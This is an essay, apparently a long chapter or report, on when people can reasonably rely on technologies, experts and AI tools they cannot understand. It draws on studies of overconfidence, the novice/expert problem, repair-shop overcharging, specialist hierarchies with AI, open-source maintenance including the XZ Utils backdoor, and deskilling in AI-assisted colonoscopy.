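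A bank wants to lend to businesses that will repay it. A loan officer could try to judge their prospects directly, but a bank manager may instead follow the advice of an algorithm that compares each applicant with past borrowers, using many details, such as customer feedback, that a person would struggle to weigh. Ferreira thinks that if the algorithm sorts applicants correctly often enough, the bank and its customers can rely on it even if nobody can explain its decisions. He adds that people have always relied on each other in this way. Patients follow medical advice that they would need years of training to assess, and a court will sometimes accept another court's decision without examining its reasoning.

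Ferreira thinks that mere conformity is positively good, because people who refused it could achieve only what they could work out for themselves. Conformity also makes shared practices sturdier, since a practice that admitted only people who fully understood it would lose most of its members and leave beginners no way in. He excludes cases where understanding is the goal, as in education.

One objection is that people may follow bad advice. Ferreira replies that without mere conformity they would have failed to reach their goal anyway. He accepts that some failures are worse than others, but says it is just as easy to imagine a case where a bad process is better than none, since people can at least reform it. This is the weakest part of his argument. A driver without a satnav can ask someone the way, and if she still fails to find the house, she is late for dinner, which is a less serious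 failure than following a satnav off a cliff. Whether bad advice is worse than no advice depends on the case, and people can often find out which is worse.

Ferreira also assumes that the process achieves its end. He thinks people must judge an inscrutable process by its outcomes, since they have no other measure. A similar position in philosophy, *reliabilism*, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applies this position to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. A simulation may be opaque in Humphreys's sense, because no one can follow its calculations, but scientists can still be justified in believing its results if it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can test whether the program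 solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, compare its results with those of other models, look at its history of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge.

Only the third of these is a record in the ordinary sense. The others depend on people who understand a good deal about the simulation, even if they can't follow every step, so computational reliabilism requires more understanding than its name suggests.

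Ferreira denies that he is a reliabilist, because he is concerned with action. The bank manager can be justified in believing the algorithm's verdict on an applicant without knowing when the algorithm will go wrong, how to repair it, or whom to hold responsible. Ferreira's own model doesn't provide this knowledge either, but he thinks people can benefit from the advice without it.

### When conditions change

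Almost all these philosophers would say that the driver can reasonably follow her satnav's instruction to turn left in an ordinary town under normal conditions. They disagree about whether the satnav's good record is enough to make relying on it reasonable, or whether someone must also understand why it works. This disagreement matters most when she drives somewhere unlike the places where it has worked well.

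Ferreira grants that merely conforming is second best. A child who has only been warned about the stove has no reason to avoid a hot iron, unlike one who understands that hot things burn. Similarly, a bank manager who notices that the algorithm considers customer reviews, but doesn't know how much weight it gives them, can't use this to judge a new kind of applicant. Wrongly believing that the reviews decide the outcome would be worse, because the manager would then make bad loans with confidence.

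A good record can also depend on something nobody intended. Ferreira mentions programs for diagnosing skin cancer that had learned to associate rulers in photographs with cancer, because doctors more often put rulers next to growths that turned out to be cancerous. Such a program could do well on pictures like those it had learned from and fail in a clinic where nobody used rulers, or where everybody did. Somebody had to ask what the program was responding to, because more successes on the same kind of picture would not have exposed the problem.

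A technology's record justifies relying on it only in similar conditions, but reliabilists have long had difficulty saying which conditions count as similar. A satnav that has been right on 990 of 1,000 journeys has a good record overall. It may have a poor one on mountain tracks, and none on roads that a flood has just closed. To choose the relevant record, someone has to know which differences matter, and that requires some understanding of how the technology works. With the Patriot missile system, the relevant difference was how long the system had been running.

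Nickel thinks that designers should make it clear what a technology is and isn't designed to do. For example, a warning that the map doesn't cover forest tracks would let a driver using satellite navigation stop in time without learning anything about satellites. Record and Miller expect more of the driver. They think that sensing that something is wrong with the route is sometimes not enough, and that a responsible driver must consciously try to work out what the problem is. This seems right when she is alone on a mountain at night, but excessive in a town where she can turn round.

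The attitude Nguyen describes makes it harder to notice that conditions have changed, whoever is responsible for noticing, because a person who trusts in his sense is disposed not to ask. Drivers also acquire the habit of not asking on easy journeys, as climbers do in practice falls, and it doesn't stop by itself when the road gets worse. Nguyen wants people to use this attitude with great care, but that is hard because its purpose is to save attention.

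Somebody should understand a technology well enough to say where its track record stops applying. If somebody does, a good record is enough for most users most of the time. But having such a person doesn't guarantee safety, as the bridge near Quebec City showed. Nickel recounts that Cooper, an expert on bridges, extended a cantilever bridge design beyond the range in which engineers had used it before, without enough testing. Engineers and workers at the site could see increasing signs of strain as the bridge went up, but Cooper was out of touch with them.

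## How users judge their own knowledge and choose whom to believe

A user who relies on others to understand how a technology works still has to judge where his own knowledge stops and whom to believe beyond that point. Psychologists have tested the first judgment many times and found that people are not very good at it. Philosophers and economists have mostly studied the second, which gets difficult when specialists disagree or have something to sell.

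### Zippers, toilets and helium rain

In the best-known experiment, from 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. The participants next wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

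The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that people's initial ratings of their own knowledge averaged about the middle of the scale. The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale graduate students, but the result has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

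Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and how to cook pasta less than their knowledge of mechanisms. Mechanisms therefore seem to be a special case, and people probably don't lower their ratings after explaining one just because the writing was hard. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this is partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A good abstraction makes a device so easy to operate that the user may not notice he doesn't know how its parts work. Meyers et al. (2023) found that trying to explain one thing also shows people that they understand unrelated things less well than they thought, so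 participants probably learn about their own tendency to overestimate as well as about the thing they explained.

People overrate their understanding, and some researchers hoped that making them notice this would make political arguments less heated. In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about a policy after trying to explain how it would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three failed attempts to replicate this result, and another group also failed to replicate it in 2023. Showing people that they understand less than they thought doesn't reliably change which policies they want.

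Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb then asked whether part of the feeling of understanding comes from other people. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, they described invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, without explaining them. They told participants either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives participants' average ratings of their own understanding, out of 7. In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average was 2.42 when participants were told that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they were told that scientists did not. In a later version, 257 people were reminded that a description is not an explanation, and the averages were closer, at 2.10 and 1.90.

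In the second experiment, with 106 people, some participants learned that scientists understood the phenomenon but that the government was keeping the explanation secret. They rated their own understanding at 1.77, compared with 1.93 when the scientists could share what they knew and 1.63 when the scientists knew nothing. The researchers concluded that other people's knowledge raises the feeling of understanding only when that knowledge seems accessible. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports that the same prediction held in China.

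These differences are small, and hardly anyone claimed to understand helium rain. Sloman and Rabb think that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. On a milder reading, "I understand this" partly means "I could find out", so the higher rating isn't entirely a mistake. Weber's tram passenger believed that one could find out how the tram worked at any time, which isn't possible with an official secret.

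### After a search, or with an AI assistant

A search engine makes nearly everyone's knowledge accessible, so it should make people feel that they know more. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found this in nine experiments. Medical Xpress (2015) describes the design. Participants saw common questions, such as how zippers work. Half searched the internet to confirm their explanations, and half were told not to. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers, and afterwards how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects without any help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher on the unrelated questions, although nothing they had looked up would help with them. This happened even when the search had turned up nothing useful.

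Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the finding in four experiments with a stricter comparison. People who searched online were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who read the same explanations without searching for them. *Information without knowledge*, by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, reports five experiments in which people who searched for material before a quiz did worse on it than people who received the same material directly, though they were at least as confident.

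A 2011 experiment suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers and search engines, but a large replication project could not reproduce the result in 2018. *No conclusive evidence* reports another unsuccessful attempt, with 117 people in Berlin. These failures do not undermine the results of Fisher, Goddu and Keil, because the 2011 experiment tested what comes to mind, not how people judge their own knowledge.

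Researchers have begun to run similar tests on people who use AI assistants. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants got about three more questions right than a comparison population had without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four questions. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

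These participants overrated the score they achieved with ChatGPT, whereas people asked about zippers overrated their own understanding. A user who wants a finished answer may not care who produced it, but he does need to know how likely it is to be wrong. Most participants asked ChatGPT once per question and accepted its answer, which gave them little chance to find out how reliable it was. The AI system was also an older one. A better system would make fewer mistakes for users to miss, which would narrow the gap between their actual and estimated scores without making them any better at judging.

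### Surer than the makers

People who use a technology can be more certain about it than the people who build it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reached this conclusion from interviews with people who designed, managed and criticised the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he drew a curve showing how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the work. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, lower among those who use it and are committed to the programme, and highest among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. He called the dip in the middle the *certainty trough*.

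The trough arises because an abstraction leaves out its makers' doubts along with the details of how it was made. The engineers who produce a figure for a missile's accuracy know which tests went badly and what they had to assume, but the officer who plans with the figure sees only the number. The doubts about missile accuracy were substantial, because the United States tested its long-range missiles across the Pacific but would have fired them over the North Pole, and critics asked how anyone could know that the figures would hold there.

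MacKenzie's curve is a sketch with no measured values, and it doesn't fit every technology. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the 1990s, reported in 2005 that some had become so attached to their models that they lost sight of the flaws. Scientists who worked with weather observations, who were in a sense users of the models, were sometimes more critical. Builders' doubts depend on seeing failures, and someone who works on a model all day may see fewer of them than someone who compares its results with observations.

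The certainty trough gives users a reason to ask the people closest to a technology what worries them, as well as whether it works. Those people may have reasons to keep quiet, as Fujitsu's staff did about Horizon.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Users are better at judging who knows what than at judging their own knowledge. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008) argue in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* that adults have a strong sense of how knowledge clusters in other people's minds, and use it to decide whom to ask. Keil (2003) thinks, in *Folkscience*, that this ability partly makes up for how thin people's own explanations are. For example, a driver can take a noisy gearbox to a mechanic without knowing anything about gears.

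A car owner may have to decide whom to believe when one mechanic wants to replace the gearbox and another thinks a cheap sensor has failed. Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and listed five sources of evidence that a novice could use. The owner can listen to each mechanic's arguments for their own view and against the other's. She can find out how many other experts agree with each of them, and consult people who assess experts, including the bodies that award their qualifications. She can also look for interests and biases, such as the first mechanic's profit on a new gearbox, and check both mechanics' track records.

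Goldman found trouble with most of these. The novice can't check many of the premises in an expert's argument, so she may have to go by how it is conducted, for example by whether one expert answers the other's objections. That favours good debaters. Counting experts can mislead too, and Goldman used probability theory to show when it does. Suppose that a mechanic reports a gearbox fault in 90 percent of cars that have one and in 10 percent of cars that don't. Let A be the first mechanic's report of a fault and B a second mechanic's. The evidence from both together is

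P(A and B | fault) / P(A and B | no fault) = [P(A | fault) / P(A | no fault)] × [P(B | A, fault) / P(B | A, no fault)].

The first ratio on the right is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the second mechanic is equally accurate and examines the car independently, the second ratio is also 9, and together they multiply the odds of a fault by 81. If he just repeats what the first mechanic said, he would report a fault whether or not there was one, so the second ratio is 1 and the driver learns nothing from him. Starting from even odds, she should be almost 99 percent sure of a fault if the second mechanic is independent, and 90 percent sure if he is repeating the first. Similarly, five garages that all read the same error code from the car's computer are closer to one independent opinion than to five.

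Goldman had most hope for track records as a way for novices to judge experts. A novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain date, but anyone can go outside on that date and look. If the astronomer is right often enough, the novice has good evidence of expertise without following any of the reasoning.

### Does it take an expert to recognise one?

In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Elijah Millgram doubts that such methods can work. He thinks specialised fields differ in what they count as a good argument, so even a well-educated expert in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. A person would already need to be an expert in a field to identify its experts. An argument for using a certain kind of shielding in a nuclear reactor may start in particle physics, pass through chemistry and end in nuclear engineering, with nobody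 able to assess all of it.

In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen replies to Millgram that experts are people who reliably get good results, and that outsiders can recognise some of these results, which he calls litmus tests. For example, an outsider can give a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower an axe and see whether they hit a target. Nguyen can't follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning, but he trusts the field because planes generally don't crash.

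When a field has no obvious litmus test, a layperson can judge it by the success of other fields that depend on it. A layperson can't assess a result in theoretical physics, but nuclear engineers depend on theoretical physics, and anyone can see whether reactors work. Philip Kitcher called this indirect calibration. It can also lower trust. If several fields that draw on a school of economics began to fail their own tests, an outsider would have reason to suspect that school, even without reading its work. Nguyen accepts that this method gives people only very distant control over what they believe, and that it doesn't work for fields with no links to any other. He still thinks it is much better than believing anyone who claims authority.

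Litmus tests work best for judging whole fields and for detecting failures that everybody can see. Planes stay up, which is evidence that aeronautical engineers are generally competent. To judge one engineer, an outsider has to trust the field's own way of ranking its members, but engineers ranked Theodore Cooper very highly before his bridge collapsed. The brain-imaging software passed every test an outsider could have set, because its users kept publishing results.

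In *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* (2024), Neil Levy agrees that criteria like Goldman's are useful when people choose an expert. But Goldman and his successors also wanted the criteria to answer a sceptic who doubts that novices can ever be justified in believing one expert over another when experts disagree. Levy argues that only an expert could apply the criteria well enough to do this. He thinks a novice who tries is at least as unreliable as an expert who passes judgment on someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He recommends giving up on the novice/expert problem and working on better trust instead.

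Track records show why Levy has a point. A mechanic who has been right about 40 petrol cars has a good record, but someone has to know whether it carries over to an electric one. Reliabilists face the same difficulty in deciding which conditions count as similar, and a novice is in the worst position to solve it. But a driver with a noisy gearbox needs to pick a garage, not refute a sceptic, and Levy agrees that the criteria will help her pick a better one.

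Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, considers what people should do if the criteria don't settle whom to believe. In 2021 a British advisory committee declined to recommend Covid vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, because of uncertainty about safety, while the American public health agency recommended them. Watson argues that when experts on the same question disagree, the public should suspend judgment until the experts settle it, and should certainly not ask non-experts to break the tie, since only another expert's judgment can offset an expert's.

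The British government approved the vaccines anyway, citing the effects of isolation on schooling and mental health. Watson doesn't count this as the same kind of disagreement, because the committee had considered medical risk and the government was weighing that risk against other things. Users can also decide what a risk or an inconvenience is worth, even though they can't overrule a specialist about how something works. A surgeon may be right that an operation would relieve chronic pain, and the patient may reasonably refuse it because recovery would mean six months without seeing the grandchildren.

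Suspending judgment is good advice about what to believe, but people often still have to act. The parents of a 12-year-old had to accept the vaccine or go without it, and the driver has to decide what to do about her gearbox.

### Paying for what one cannot judge

The driver's mechanic also makes money from his advice. Economists use the term *credence good* for a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed or properly done. According to *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, sellers can take advantage of this through overtreatment (doing more than the customer needs), undertreatment (doing too little) and overcharging (charging for more than they provided). *The effect of priming on fraud* gives the examples of a mechanic who replaces an engine that needed only a tune-up and a taxi driver who takes a stranger the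 long way round.

In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer worked out the conditions under which a profit-seeking seller would be honest. Suppose a car needs either a minor repair, which costs the garage €20, or a major one, which costs it €60. Only the garage knows which repair the car needs. If it charges €50 for a minor repair and €120 for a major one, it earns €30 on the first and €60 on the second, so it has a reason to recommend the major one.

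One remedy is *verifiability*, meaning the customer can see which repair the garage did, for instance by asking for the old parts. The garage then can't charge for a major repair it never did. If it charges €50 and €90, it earns €30 on either repair and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Customers who understand this should prefer garages with equal margins.

The other remedy is *liability*, which requires the garage to leave the car working. Suppose customers can't see which repair they got, so the garage charges everyone €70. It can't do a minor repair on a car that needs a major one, because the car would still be broken. It has no reason to do a major repair where a minor one is enough, because that would cost it another €40. Every car therefore gets the right repair, although owners with minor faults subsidise the others. With neither remedy, the garage would do the minor repair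 every time and charge for the major one. Customers who expected this might stay away.

Both remedies depend on other assumptions, including that a customer stays with the garage that made the diagnosis. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter reported in 2011 that among 936 people who played buyers and sellers for money, liability made a large difference and verifiability very little. A later explanation for verifiability's weak effect is that equal margins give a seller no financial reason to prefer either repair, so even slight goodwill or ill will towards the customer can decide which one the seller chooses. Sellers may also be unsure of the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) found, both in theory and in an experiment, that this uncertainty led to fewer appropriate services and less trade.

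### The same computer in 61 repair shops

For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) had identical computers taken to 61 randomly chosen repair shops in Austria. Each computer's only fault was a destroyed memory module, which a shop should normally be able to replace within half an hour. Some customers said they needed a receipt, and others said they needed one because their insurance would pay. The customers otherwise behaved identically.

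*Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016) reports that customers paying for themselves got an average bill of €70.17, while insured customers got one of €128.68, 83 percent more. In five cases shops did unnecessary repairs for insured customers, and these bills averaged €200.58. But most of the difference, €41.11, came from working time. On the 27 bills that listed hours, the same job took an average of 33 minutes for self-paying customers and 61 minutes for insured ones. When the researchers asked 15 shops why insured customers pay more, most chose the answer that these customers care less about the cost because somebody else is paying.

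Undertreatment was rare. The shops fixed 58 of the 61 computers, presumably because any customer can tell whether a computer works. But they padded the part of the job that the customer couldn't see. The experiment doesn't show how many of the customers without insurance paid too much, since €70 may have been a fair price or a slightly inflated one.

In an experiment published in 2023, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had customers tell repair shops what they thought was wrong after looking it up online. A correct diagnosis did not lower the price, and an incorrect one more than doubled it. Shops' online ratings did not predict their prices. Customers who are too confident in what they found online could therefore end up paying for repairs they asked for but didn't need. They would probably do better to describe the symptoms and, if the repair is expensive enough to justify it, pay someone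 else for a second opinion.

### When an AI system corrects the adviser

Specialists now use AI systems to check their own work, so a client may have both a person and a program to judge. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students choosing courses with an adviser's help. For about half of them, the selection included a course that the rules didn't allow, and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or worked with an AI assistant that flagged the mistake automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but nobody could check it. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the adviser again.

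| How the adviser worked | Nothing to correct | Mistake made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| With a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| With an AI assistant that the adviser could ask | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| With an AI assistant that checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The students rated the adviser lower for the mistake, although it did them no harm, and did not rate the AI assistant higher for catching it. The adviser's rating seemed to drop less when checking was automatic, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The students had little basis for judging the AI assistant because it was never wrong and gave no explanations. They also risked only a badly planned term, which is mild compared with a wrong diagnosis.

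In the versions without a mistake, the student being advised had chosen only permitted courses, so the adviser had nothing to miss. The students therefore gave their highest ratings to advisers whose competence nobody had tested, and lower ratings to advisers who had made a mistake and corrected it. Kim and colleagues point out that hiding errors from clients isn't always ethical or practical. Still, the ratings give advisers a reason to correct mistakes out of clients' sight, which keeps clients from learning whether anyone is checking.

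## Who becomes a specialist, and who pays for it

A client can choose between advisers only if enough people have learned the work, which usually takes years and costs somebody money. Economists have a simple model in which the number of specialists an organisation needs depends heavily on how much everyone else can do without help.

### One specialist for a hundred workers

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, considered workers who meet problems of varying difficulty. Teaching every worker to solve every problem would be wasteful, because most would hardly ever use what they learned about the rare ones. It also takes time to find out who can solve a given problem. Garicano showed that, under these conditions, it makes sense for workers to learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the others to specialists.

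Let F(z) be the share of problems that a worker with knowledge *z* can solve, so that the worker passes on the remaining 1 − F(z). Let *h* be the time a specialist spends on each question, as a fraction of the time in which a worker meets one problem. If *n* workers share a specialist, their questions fill the specialist's time when *h* × *n* × (1 − F(z)) = 1. This gives

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − F(z))).

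Suppose each worker meets one problem a day, and a specialist takes a tenth of a day to answer a question. If workers can solve 90 percent of their problems, a hundred workers pass on ten questions a day, enough to occupy one specialist full-time. If they can solve only 80 percent, they pass on twenty, and the organisation needs twice as many specialists although its workers are only slightly less able.

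The arrangement solves more problems because the specialist works on the ones that need specialist knowledge. If they worked separately, the hundred workers would solve 90 problems a day and a specialist who can solve 99 percent of problems would solve about one more, whereas together they solve 99. In practice an organisation would need more specialists than the formula gives, because questions arrive unevenly and a specialist whose day was exactly full would never catch up after a busy morning.

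Garicano and Hubbard, in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, tested a version of the model using 1992 census data on thousands of American law offices. In larger markets, where lawyers can specialise more narrowly, more of them worked in hierarchies, and each partner had more associates. The model predicts this pattern if firms are trying to make the most of their partners' scarce knowledge.

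### Adding AI to the model

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI agents that all have the same knowledge. All of these agents can answer questions, but only autonomous ones can do a worker's job. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, and that there is always more work to do, so nobody becomes unemployed. The effects depend on how much the AI knows and whether it is autonomous.

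| AI in the model | What people do differently | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with a worker's knowledge | The best specialists help AI agents instead of people, and some workers become specialists | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous, with a specialist's knowledge | The least knowledgeable ask AI for help, and some specialists return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
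| Only able to answer questions | The least knowledgeable can solve hard problems without a human specialist | The least knowledgeable gain most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI |

An example shows why the best specialists do so well in the first case. Suppose an AI agent can solve 80 percent of problems. There are too many agents for people to assist, so some work alone and solve 0.8 problems a day each. Competition therefore sets an agent's daily rent at the value of 0.8 problems. If *h* is 0.1, a specialist who can solve 99 percent of problems can assist 50 agents. Together they solve 49.5 problems a day. Rent takes the value of 40, and the specialist earns the value of the other 9.5, nearly ten times what she could produce alone. A specialist who can solve 85 percent would earn the value of only 2.5.

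Real knowledge doesn't fit on one scale, and *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the model to problems that need several kinds of knowledge. If each problem has two parts, whose difficulties vary evenly and independently, a person who can handle 90 percent of the first parts and 50 percent of the second parts solves 45 percent of the problems, and so does an AI with the opposite strengths. If they could combine their knowledge perfectly, they would solve 81 percent, and it would make little sense to call either one the specialist.

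Ide and Talamàs take each person's knowledge as given, so nobody in their model learns from working. They mention anecdotal evidence that junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners now that AI does some of the juniors' tasks. If the analysts were learning from those tasks, the banks may be saving money now but could have too few partners later.

### Will anyone choose the neglected work?

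Even a group with plenty of specialists can have too many on one job and none on another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), using a model of scientific research. In the model, researchers choose between two methods of finding the structure of an important molecule. Each additional researcher makes a method more likely to succeed, but adds less than the one before.

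Suppose ten researchers are trying to find a structure. There is a 60 percent chance that method A is the right one, a 30 percent chance that B is, and a 10 percent chance that neither will work. One person using the right method has a 50 percent chance of success, and each additional person halves the chance of failure. If all ten choose A because it is more promising, they have just under a 60 percent chance of finding the structure. If five work on each method, they have an 87 percent chance.

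Kitcher argued that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between methods. Suppose they want the credit for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With seven people on method A and three on method B, each has an 8 to 9 percent chance of getting the credit, and nobody could do better by switching. The group's chance of success is then 86 percent, almost the best possible, even though each researcher sought only the credit.

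Kitcher's mechanism requires researchers to know roughly how promising each method is and how many others are using it. It also requires a reward, such as credit for a discovery. Maintainers get very little credit for keeping a program working for another year, and the many people who rely on the program may not know its name. The mechanism therefore gives some reason to expect a good spread of people over new problems, but much less reason to expect anybody to look after old software.

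### Software that everybody uses

Much of that software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code for free. Economists call such software a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and the makers can't easily exclude anyone. Suppose 10,000 companies would each lose $1,000 a year if a component had no maintainer, and a maintainer would cost $150,000. Together the companies would lose $10 million a year, but no single company has a reason to pay $150,000 to avoid losing $1,000 a year.

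*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting the widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each program it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion. Companies would really lose less than this without open-source software, since they would share the work, buy a substitute or do without. But the gap between the figures shows how much money companies save by sharing. Hoffmann and his colleagues also found that 5 percent of the developers had produced 96 percent of the value by the larger measure.

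XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing data, is part of nearly every version of the Linux operating system. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2022 people he didn't know began to complain on its mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project." Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful corrections since the previous year, and Collin gradually gave Jia Tan control of the project.

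In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door. On many Linux computers it would have let anyone with a certain key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Part of the code was disguised as test data, and the part that activated it was only in the packaged release, so someone reading the public source code could easily have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and wanted to know why. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most people use.

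Funding might have helped Collin find a trustworthy colleague sooner, but it would not necessarily have stopped the attack. Jia Tan offered him competent help for free, and an overworked maintainer might have accepted it even if he were paid.

Maintainers have since received some money. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects in its first two years, and later started to pay individual maintainers. In November 2024 the code-hosting company GitHub announced a fund of $1.25 million to improve the security of 125 projects, or $10,000 each. A company that joins the Open Source Pledge, which also began in 2024, promises to give maintainers at least $2,000 a year for every developer the company employs.

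The European Union has also changed the law. From September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report weaknesses in their products that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also check the open-source components they build in, tell the maintainers about any weakness they find, and share the code for any fix they write. Volunteers who don't earn money from their software are exempt. But the Act doesn't require manufacturers to pay them, and more reports could mean more unpaid work. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60 percent of maintainers said they were unpaid.

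These grants help, but $10,000 pays for only a month or two of an experienced programmer's time. Funders also tend to notice a component only after it fails. Technology companies pledged nearly $4 million to support important open-source projects in 2014, after a serious flaw called Heartbleed was found in the encryption software OpenSSL, but Collin was still working without pay ten years later.

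### Ironies of automation

Money can attract people to a specialist's job, but they also need a way to learn it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can take away the chance to learn. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails, but people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. When the machine does fail, conditions are probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before, despite having gone weeks or months without practice.

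Bainbridge thought that early automated plants worked partly because their operators had once run the process by hand, experience that later operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

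In Garicano's model, workers solve 90 percent of the problems and specialists solve the other 10 percent. Bainbridge's argument implies that people may learn to solve the 10 percent by solving the 90 percent. If so, an organisation that automates the easy problems needs fewer specialists for a while but loses its usual way of producing them. This conclusion depends on whether experienced people lose skill when a machine does part of their work, and whether beginners learn less when a machine helps them.

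### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious places on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done there without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

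The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The difference of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

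In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, gives several reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any decline was probably in the detection of less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a general trend could explain the decline. The review found no other study with direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided skill.

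Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, so a change in attention seems more likely than forgetting. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when the AI was marking the screen. Doctors who had got used to waiting for a mark might search less widely when the AI was off.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, differences that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found one in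 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. AI helped them while they used it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better afterwards than before.

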